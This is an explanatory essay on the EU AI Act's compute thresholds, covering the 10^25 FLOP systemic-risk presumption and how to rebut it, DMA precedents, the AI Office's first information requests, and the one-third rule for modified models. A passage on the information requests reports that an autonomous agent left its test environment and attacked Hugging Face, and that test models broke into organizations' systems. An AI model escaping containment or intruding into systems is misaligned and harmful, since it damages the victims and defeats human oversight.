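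Whichever method a developer uses, the Commission counts every operation the same, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. An 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to the shorter format. If the calculation uses a chip's peak speed, the developer has to enter the speed for the format it trained in. Nvidia's H100 chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained entirely in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit speed would report about half the true figure.

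Paragraph 120 requires the estimate to be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, so an error of that size would be too large. This margin is much more generous than the draft's, under which the AI Office automatically accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission explains that precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example when a developer makes its estimate before training ends.

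Because estimates are allowed to be off by up to 30%, a developer that reports 9 × 10^22 FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10^23, which is over the line. An estimate is safely under the line only if it is below about 7.7 × 10^22, and safely over only if it is above about 1.43 × 10^23. Two of the Commission's eight models, the image generator and the 600-million-parameter language model, are between these figures. The Commission has not explained in the annex how it would treat such a model, but it expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. For a start-up in this range, complying may be cheaper than arguing about utilization.

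All of this relies heavily on developers' honesty. The Commission can demand information and fine a developer that breaks the rules, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing compute-threshold regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

### What developers can leave out

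Even the cumulative count has exclusions. The European Commission gives examples in paragraph 119 and notes that the list may change with technology.

| Computation left out | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | They diagnose the model without making it more capable |
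| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data | They improve the model only through what people learn from them |
| Training the "teacher" in distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score the main model's answers | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | None given |

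Leaving out public synthetic data makes sense for a developer that collects text from the internet and can't tell which of it a model wrote. It makes less sense for a developer that generated the data itself. Read literally, the exclusion would let that developer reduce its cumulative count by publishing the data set.

Excluding failed experiments is easier to defend. If a developer tries ten ways of generating data and discards nine, those nine contribute nothing to the finished model. But a failed experiment can be hard to distinguish from discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples in one batch and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts, whereas if it abandons a whole batch because the method didn't work, none of that batch's compute does.

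Excluding the compute used to train teachers and reward models seems inconsistent with the general rule, because a good teacher or reward model plainly contributes to the finished model's capabilities. The reason for excluding teachers may be practical, since a developer often uses another company's model as the teacher and has no way of knowing how much compute went into it. The AI Office acknowledged a similar difficulty with synthetic data from other companies' models and proposed to accept reasonable estimates. The exclusion covers only the teacher's training, so the compute used to generate private data for the new model with the teacher still appears to count towards the cumulative total.

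To save memory, training software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. This doesn't train the model any further. A developer using the hardware method may have to subtract these repeated calculations, because they register as chip usage just as new ones do.

### The current status of the guidelines

The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 18 July 2025, as document C(2025) 5045. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), this was formally still a draft, which the Commission would adopt once it was translated into all the EU's official languages. The Commission reportedly adopted the guidelines on 19 November 2025, as C(2025) 7719.

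As of early December 2026, 10^23 FLOP appears to remain the current figure, although Mayer Brown has given dates that would imply a newer version of the guidelines. In July 2026, the firm dated them 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. These are probably errors, because the first date is exactly a year after the Commission approved the text and the firm reported the same 10^23 figure. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still bears the date 18 July 2025. It offers the guidelines in all 24 languages and mentions no revision.

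The guidelines are non-binding (paragraph 9), so ignoring the 10^23 line does not in itself break the law. But a developer that does so because it wrongly believes its model is not general-purpose has breached the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

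The AI Office quickly began using its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission could amend or withdraw the guidelines in response to enforcement experience, court rulings, or changes in technology or the market. In April 2025, the AI Office thought benchmarks were too immature to be used to decide which models are general-purpose, but the Commission has left open using them in future.

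## The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption and how a provider can rebut it

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of 27 July 2026, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". This threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP figure in the guidelines. Models with such capabilities fall in the systemic-risk class, which carries the heaviest duties, but a provider can rebut the presumption.

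### From a compute count to a legal class

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

A model enters the class as soon as it meets the condition, without a Commission decision. From then on, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

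Article 51(1)(a) refers to capabilities, so a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would also belong in the class if it matched the most advanced models. The presumption would not apply to it, so somebody would have to show its capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Commission can specify these tools in a delegated act, a measure that it adopts under the Act and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission considers that, until it does so, only a compute figure can trigger the duty to notify (modified models have a separate figure). The developer of the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model would therefore have safety duties on paper but no duty to notify.

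### Notifying before training starts

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will cross it. The second trigger matters more in practice, because the Commission expects developers to estimate cumulative training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start when the estimate is made.

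If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model, even after release. A provider that releases a model at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^23 FLOP on updates a year later has to notify at that point. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, warns that cumulative counting could lead developers to skip minor safety changes to stay below the threshold. This seems a real risk only for models already very close to it.

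Under the Commission's wording, a developer must notify when its model is "reasonably likely" to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It is debatable whether this covers a company that has reserved the chips but may stop training halfway. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training, and ask for more clarity about how certain developers must be.

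The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it. Providers file the notification through EU SEND, a confidential online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

### What the provider has to show

A provider presents its arguments with the notification. Because this can happen before the model is trained, the European Commission accepts forecasts as well as results. For example, a provider can train several small versions of the model, plot their scores against compute and extrapolate to full size.

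The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Providers should submit actual or predicted benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises them to describe anything else that affects capability:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the developer selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
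- the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once.

The Commission compares the model with the "most advanced models" at the time of notification, so a score that would have been among the best in 2023 may now support a rebuttal. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and whether that much compute still suggests a leading model.

A provider could instead concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out basing this argument on safeguards. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing, though the safeguards can count towards meeting those duties. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could escape the classification by promising the precautions required of classified models, and would then have no duty under these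 rules to maintain them.

Providers have few arguments left under this second route. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics", and the definition of systemic risk mentions reach, so a provider might argue that only a few laboratories will use its model. The Commission gives no example of such an argument that would succeed.

### The burden and the standard of proof

The European Commission places the "burden of adducing evidence" on the provider. This seems to mean a duty to produce evidence, which is lighter than a duty to prove the claim. Article 52(3) appears to go further, because it requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated where the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. A provider would presumably lose if the evidence were evenly balanced, since it would not have demonstrated this.

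When a provider makes arguments about its model's capabilities, the Commission asks whether it has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". This may be easier to meet than what Article 52(3) requires, because a provider can call a presumption into question without disproving it. But "manifestly" suggests that the presumption's weakness must be plain from the file, so a plausible case that needs months of further testing might fail. Article 52 does not use the word, and the Court of Justice could settle on a different standard.

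Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The final decision must give reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it.

### An inefficient model that trails the leaders

Suppose a company in Lyon plans a dense model with 250 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training will take

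6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The design is wasteful. A competitor whose model uses only 30 billion parameters per token could train it on 15 trillion tokens with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the 10^25 threshold, and might well end up with the better model.

The Lyon company notifies the Commission before training the full model. It has already trained five small versions, and it uses their results to predict that the model will score 55% on a set of hard science questions, on which the best models score above 90%. It predicts similar gaps in mathematics and coding, and encloses the model's design and a description of the data.

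This is a fairly strong case, because the gap is wide and appears on several kinds of test. The compute figure also supports it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of AI models, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, released in early 2025. That is about thirty times the Lyon total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a total of that size is weak evidence that a model is among the most advanced.

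The forecast is the weak point because five small models may predict the result of pre-training well but be of little use for predicting the effect of later reinforcement learning. The Commission might also ask about abilities that the company did not test. If the model trailed the leading models in science but matched them at breaking into computer systems, the outcome would be uncertain, because the Act doesn't specify whether a model has to match the leaders generally or in a single field. The company should test such abilities before it files.

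The timing of the Commission's decision could matter as much as its content. With 10,000 chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days and finish after 43. The systemic-risk duties begin when the model meets the condition, and filing a rebuttal does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the arguments before day 29, the company should never have those duties. Acceptance takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider, so if that happens on day 100, the company will have had the duties for 71 days.

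A rejection on day 100 would confirm that the duties had applied since day 29. A company that had done nothing while it waited would have been in breach for ten weeks.

If the company later added a long stage of reinforcement learning and the science score rose to 85%, it would have to notify the Commission again, because the facts behind the decision to accept its case had changed substantially. It would also have to do so if the original information turned out to be seriously incomplete or misleading. In either case, the Commission could then reverse its decision and put the model in the class.

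The procedure has a gap for older models. A model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission may be far behind two years later. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model individually. The article provides no equivalent for a model that entered the class because of its compute.

### Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act

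The "manifestly" test has a precedent in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the most powerful online platforms. Under Article 3 of the DMA, a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has a significant impact on the EU market, holds an entrenched position and runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers. The law presumes that a company meets these criteria if it reaches certain financial and user thresholds. The company must have had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

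Under the DMA, as under the AI Act, a company presents its counterarguments with its notification and must show that its case is exceptional. Under Recital 23, the Commission should disregard claims that a platform's conduct makes markets more efficient, much as it disregards safeguards when it classifies a model under the AI Act.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. It argued that most of its market value came from its business in China, that TikTok was not part of a wider ecosystem of services, and that TikTok's users also used rival platforms. The EU's General Court rejected ByteDance's challenge on 17 July 2024, in case T-1077/23. The court considered ByteDance's worldwide value relevant because, together with TikTok's many European users, it reflected the company's ability to make money from those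 users. It also noted that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram. The court approved the Commission's standard of proof. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

Other companies succeeded. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although they met the numerical thresholds. After longer investigations, it reached the same conclusion in February 2024 about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service.

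Rebuttal is therefore difficult but possible. Bing and Edge had many users but were far behind Google's search engine and browser, whereas TikTok was catching up with the market leaders. The Lyon company's position is more like Bing's. A developer whose models are six months behind the frontier and gaining on it would be more like TikTok, and I expect the Commission would reject its arguments.

An AI developer also has less evidence for a rebuttal than a platform does. Gmail's owner could cite years of data on how people used the service, while a developer that notifies before training has only forecasts. A gatekeeper has six months after its designation before most duties apply, but a model provider gets no such period. Comparison with rivals is easier for the developer because their models' test scores are often public, whereas deciding whether an email service is an "important gateway"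 takes considerable judgement.

### Designation by the Commission

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of recital 111, they include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

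The provider's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months it can request a reassessment, but only if it gives "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If a provider crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate its model, but the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may also have to pay a fine.

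The Digital Markets Act (DMA) offers a precedent for designation below numerical thresholds. In April 2024, after an investigation, the Commission designated Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, although it did not meet the user thresholds.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any designation of an AI model, or any decision accepting or rejecting a rebuttal. It also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A provider may have tried to rebut the presumption in private, since the whole exchange can be confidential.

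The largest developers probably have little interest in rebutting the presumption, since a company that advertises its newest model as the best in the world can hardly tell the Commission that it trails the leaders. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page. Smaller developers just above the threshold are more likely to attempt a rebuttal.

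### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The newest entries date from around mid-2025, so the current number must be higher. Epoch AI does not count separate versions of the same base model.

Many of the estimates are rough, because developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly. Epoch AI may then estimate it from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider relying on the estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded the 10^25 threshold.

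Nine of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are at or below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could change their legal position. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP.

The number of models above the threshold will grow quickly if it stays at 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Even a threshold ten times higher would soon cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranges from about 10 to about 80, depending mainly on investment and on how many developers keep up with the largest training runs.

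### The dispute over raising the line

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without new legislation, and several governments and companies have urged it to.

The industry submission asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025, arguing that the current one covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI's estimates put both listed models from the French company Mistral below 10^26 FLOP, so the presumption would no longer apply to them. Bertuzzi also named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among experts who supported revising the threshold and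 adding a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already contains one.

The Commission has been slow to review the threshold. In February 2026, an internal note listed the review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that dozens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review". The law still contained the 10^25 FLOP figure in late July 2026, and no amendment appears to have followed.

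The best argument for raising the threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of about half that amount identified the most advanced models of the time, but it no longer does. A regulator with hundreds of models to supervise would also have less time for the few that concern it most.

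Opponents of raising the threshold can point out that, because training methods have improved, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. According to a comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models probably exceed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also miss more of the highly capable models trained with less compute.

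Much of the disagreement is about whether systemic risk is relative to other models or absolute. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a more capable model. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours the relative view, but under recital 111 thresholds should also be strong predictors of systemic risk, and a purely relative threshold might not be.

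Raising the threshold would also shift work from developers, who know their models best, to the Commission, which would have to find the dangerous models below it. That is a good reason to keep the threshold fairly low and make rebuttals quick, at least until the Commission has reliable tests of capability. It may not have them soon, since LexisNexis reports that the same internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. But a low threshold becomes harder to defend as the number of models grows, unless the AI Office can handle dozens of rebuttals a year.

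Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the threshold, with ongoing assessment by regulators and experts. Developers would then at least know when it might change.

### The first information requests

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. If these are not enough, the European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require safety measures, impose fines and order a provider to withdraw its model from the market. It used the first of these powers in August 2026.

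Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, puts the total number of recipients at more than 30, across the United States, Europe and Asia, so the two groups may overlap.

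Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their special duties. The AI Office called the letters "simple" requests, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers risk fines if they ignore such requests or answer misleadingly.

The requests followed several security incidents that summer. In July, an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen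 KI-Angriffen* later reported that it wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it had asked both further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

So far, the Commission has concentrated on whether providers carry out their duties. None of the public accounts mentions a question about a compute estimate or a missing notification. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call for the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about compute.

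To check a developer's count of its training compute, the AI Office would need training logs or records from the company that supplied the chips. Its power to test models lets it demand access to a model and even to source code, but neither necessarily reveals how many tokens the developer used in training or how many synthetic examples it generated and threw away.

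## The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify a model

Recital 97 of the AI Act states that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but neither the recital nor any article explains when a changed model becomes a new one. The distinction matters because Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) concludes from these provisions that a company may become a provider by placing a modified model on the market. Without some limit, every firm that fine-tuned a model on its customers' emails and sold the result would need a copyright policy for that model.

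The Commission chose to count operations rather than sort modifications by type. The same paper summarizes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg for sorting them this way. They class system prompts, minor fine-tuning and document retrieval as insubstantial, and jailbreaking, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and substantial fine-tuning as substantial. Classing jailbreaking as substantial is sensible because it can make a model more dangerous with very little training. But ordinary fine-tuning falls in both categories, so someone still has to decide how much is substantial.

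### Fixed amounts in the April 2025 draft

The AI Office first proposed fixed amounts of compute. Under its April 2025 draft, it would presume that a company that modified a model was a provider if the modification took more than a third of 10^22 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^21), the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models being 10^22.

The heavier duties of the systemic-risk class had separate tests. If the original model was already in the class, the modifier would have these duties if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original model was not in the class, the AI Office would add its compute to the modification's and apply the duties if the total was over 10^25 FLOP. This combined test covered only modifiers who knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office included this test because otherwise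 nobody would have assessed the finished model's systemic risks.

The AI Office expected few modifications to reach these amounts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) went further and stated that no publicly available model met the modification threshold. This claim is hard to believe for the lower amount. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 1.4 billion tokens, roughly ten thousand books, takes 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' estimate for Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B is about a hundred times higher. Meta was the original provider, but the draft used the same fixed amount to decide when an original provider's later training produced a distinct model.

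### From a presumption to an indicative criterion

In July 2025 the European Commission replaced the fixed amounts. A modifier now becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The one-third is therefore now measured against the compute used in another company's training run, whereas the draft measured it against a legal threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, describes the threshold as the same in both, but Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* correctly describes a change from an absolute threshold to a relative one.

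The Commission also stopped using the word "presumed" for this test. Suppose a company takes a model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and trains it on another 6 trillion, mostly Finnish and Estonian text, using 40% of the original compute. The company believes the model has become better at those two languages and is otherwise much the same.

Under the draft, the company would have had to support this belief with evidence, such as test results from before and after the training. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* described the proposed presumptions as rebuttable, so good evidence could have overturned them, but without any the company would have counted as a provider. Under the final guidelines, the burden of proof stays with the Commission. A company that offers no evidence may still lose, but it can argue in court that the 40% alone does not prove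 a significant change.

Dropping the word "presumption" matters less in practice than it seems to, because the guidelines are non-binding and the Commission cannot use them to create a presumption that binds a court. Even if the Commission had kept the word, the Court of Justice could have required it to prove a significant change. The new wording mostly describes the rule's legal force more accurately.

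Several law firms still call the one-third threshold a presumption. Bird & Bird writes that a significant change "is presumed" above a third, DLA Piper that it "will generally be presumed", and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that it "is assumed". CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the figure an "indicative rule of thumb", which is closer to the text. The stronger wording is understandable, because the Commission says it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, and it will enforce the Act accordingly. The distinction hardly matters to a client deciding whether to prepare documentation, but a client already in a dispute should not accept a burden of proof that belongs to the Commission.

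Developers can overstate the force of the guidelines too. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for references to the Act. They found one owner who said a model was not general-purpose because its compute was below 10^23 FLOP, and who attributed that threshold to the Act itself rather than to the guidelines.

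A modifier that stays below one-third could still count as a provider. For example, a company might remove a model's safeguards with very little training, and the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk. However, the EU courts have held in competition cases that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines without good reason, so a modifier at 5% that has done nothing unusual is fairly safe. CMS advises such companies to record why their changes are not significant, which takes little effort and would help if the Commission asked.

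### The argument for a relative threshold

The Commission's main argument is that a relative threshold treats large and small models equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute if the model has more parameters. For a dense model, the formula for training compute applies to both the original training and the modification, so the ratio is

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_old) = D_new / D_old.

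P, the number of parameters, cancels out, so a company modifying such a model meets the criterion if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The table shows how many extra tokens a modifier could use before reaching the lower fixed amount in the draft and the relative threshold in the final guidelines.

| Original model | Draft (3.3 × 10^21 FLOP) | Final (one third) |
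|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 930 billion | 12 trillion |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 69 billion | 5 trillion |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.4 billion | 5 trillion |

The fixed amount was clearly unfair to people who modified large models, because it allowed them hundreds of times less data than people who modified the smallest ones. The arithmetic supports the Commission's further claim that the relative threshold should not discourage anyone from modifying a small model, because the threshold is lower in FLOP but the modification also takes less compute.

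But the relative threshold treats models of the same size differently if their developers used different amounts of data. Suppose two models each have 8 billion parameters, but one was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the other on 1.5 trillion. If a law publisher trains each on another trillion tokens of legal text, it adds 7% to the first model's original compute and 67% to the second's, so it meets the one-third criterion only for the second. The same text may plausibly change the second model more, but the Commission cites no evidence that it does.

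The threshold also rises as developers train small models on more text. A company modifying the 600-million-parameter model in the table would need 12 trillion tokens to meet the criterion, and few companies could collect that many.

The relative threshold fits the copyright duties particularly badly. The Commission expects a modification above a third to involve a significant amount of data, and thinks this justifies requiring a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The AI Office had given almost the same reason for its fixed amount. But a newspaper whose archive is in the new data has no reason to care how much text the original developer used. The law publisher's trillion tokens are a large amount of text in both cases, but the criterion points to a duty to summarize them in only one.

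The threshold is extremely high for the largest models. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Grok-3's training compute, a company modifying that model would have to use more than 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to meet the criterion, which is fifteen times the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip prices, the company could spend $100 million on further training and remain below the threshold. One reason the Commission gives for the duties above the threshold is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk. That reason also applies to $100 million of further training below the threshold, since the original provider could hardly foresee its effects either.

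### When the original figure is unknown

Take the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is

(7.2 × 10^23) / 3 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Each additional token takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP, so the modifier reaches the threshold after

(2.4 × 10^23) / (4.8 × 10^10) = 5 × 10^12 tokens, or 5 trillion.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. This fallback is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lower fallback corresponds to training on about 0.7 trillion tokens.

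Suppose a company trains this model on another trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 6.7% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the same training exceeds the fallback threshold, and the Commission will probably treat the company as a provider.

The fallback is lower than the ordinary threshold for any original model above the corresponding legal line, so modifiers usually benefit from finding out how much compute the original model used. Developers who keep that figure secret make this harder for the companies that build on their work. Documentation is often missing. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a model card, the page that describes a model, for only 66% of about three million models on Hugging Face, and they did not check whether the existing cards had meaningful content. Many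 of the undocumented models are presumably small experiments that no business will build on.

A company that downloads an open model can count its parameters, so it lacks only the number of training tokens, and a rough lower bound for that might be enough. For example, if the original developer used more than 3 trillion tokens, another trillion is less than a third of the original training. The Commission's annex gives token counts for six small language models, and five of them used about 10 trillion or more. The company could reasonably argue from this that its model probably did too. The Commission has not specified whether a lower bound counts as an estimate, and it normally expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, so the company should write down its reasoning.

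### The duties of a modifier that becomes a provider

If the original model is not in the systemic-risk class, the new provider's duties are fairly light, because Recital 109 limits them to the modification. The technical documentation needs to describe only what the modifier changed, and the copyright policy and the summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. The company that trained a model on Finnish and Estonian text would describe that text and its training methods, but would not have to find out what was in the original 15 trillion tokens. A new provider based outside the EU also needs a representative there, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

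The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model is in the systemic-risk class. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties of that class.

In the draft, the AI Office said that these duties were not limited to the modification and that the modifier should reassess the risks, using any available information about the original model. The final guidelines omit this sentence. Recital 109 makes no distinction between the two classes, so a modifier could argue that its safety duties cover only what it changed. This argument seems weak, because examining only the training that one company added can't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon. CMS tells modifiers that their duties are limited to the modification, even in its example of a company whose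 training raises systemic-risk concerns. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model would be unwise to rely on that advice.

The Commission's presumption about modified systemic-risk models has a firmer legal basis when the original developer used more than 10^25 FLOP than when the Commission individually designated a model trained with less compute. In the first case, the Act itself creates the presumption, because the modified model's cumulative training compute includes the compute used to train the original. In the second, the Act contains no presumption about later versions of the model, so the modifier would have a better chance of contesting the classification in court.

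If a modifier stays below the one-third threshold and makes no significant change, it is unclear who has to document the modification. Orrick thinks the guidelines implicitly leave the original provider responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Commission's definition of a model's life cycle includes only development by the original provider or on its behalf, which suggests that the original provider doesn't have to document changes made by others. If so, nobody has to document them, and a company that builds a product on a model with 30% extra training might never learn what data that training used or what biases the data introduced.

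Orrick recommends that original providers deal with this in their contracts. They can require customers to report modifications, allow audits and reimburse any fines that result. These terms could work in a commercial licence, but an open licence that included them might no longer count as free and open-source under the Act, and the original provider would then lose its exemptions.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 1,394 model, dataset and application cards on Hugging Face that mention the EU AI Act. In 1,129 of them, the owner claims to comply or assigns responsibility to someone, often without explaining how compliance is achieved.

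### Later training by the original provider

An original provider never creates a new model by training its existing one further. The European Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf. If Moonshot had turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, using the same data and chips, the result would still have been the same model under the Act.

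The original provider already has duties for the whole model and must keep its documentation up to date, so calling each large update a new model would mainly add paperwork. A modifier, however, has no duties under these rules until it becomes a provider.

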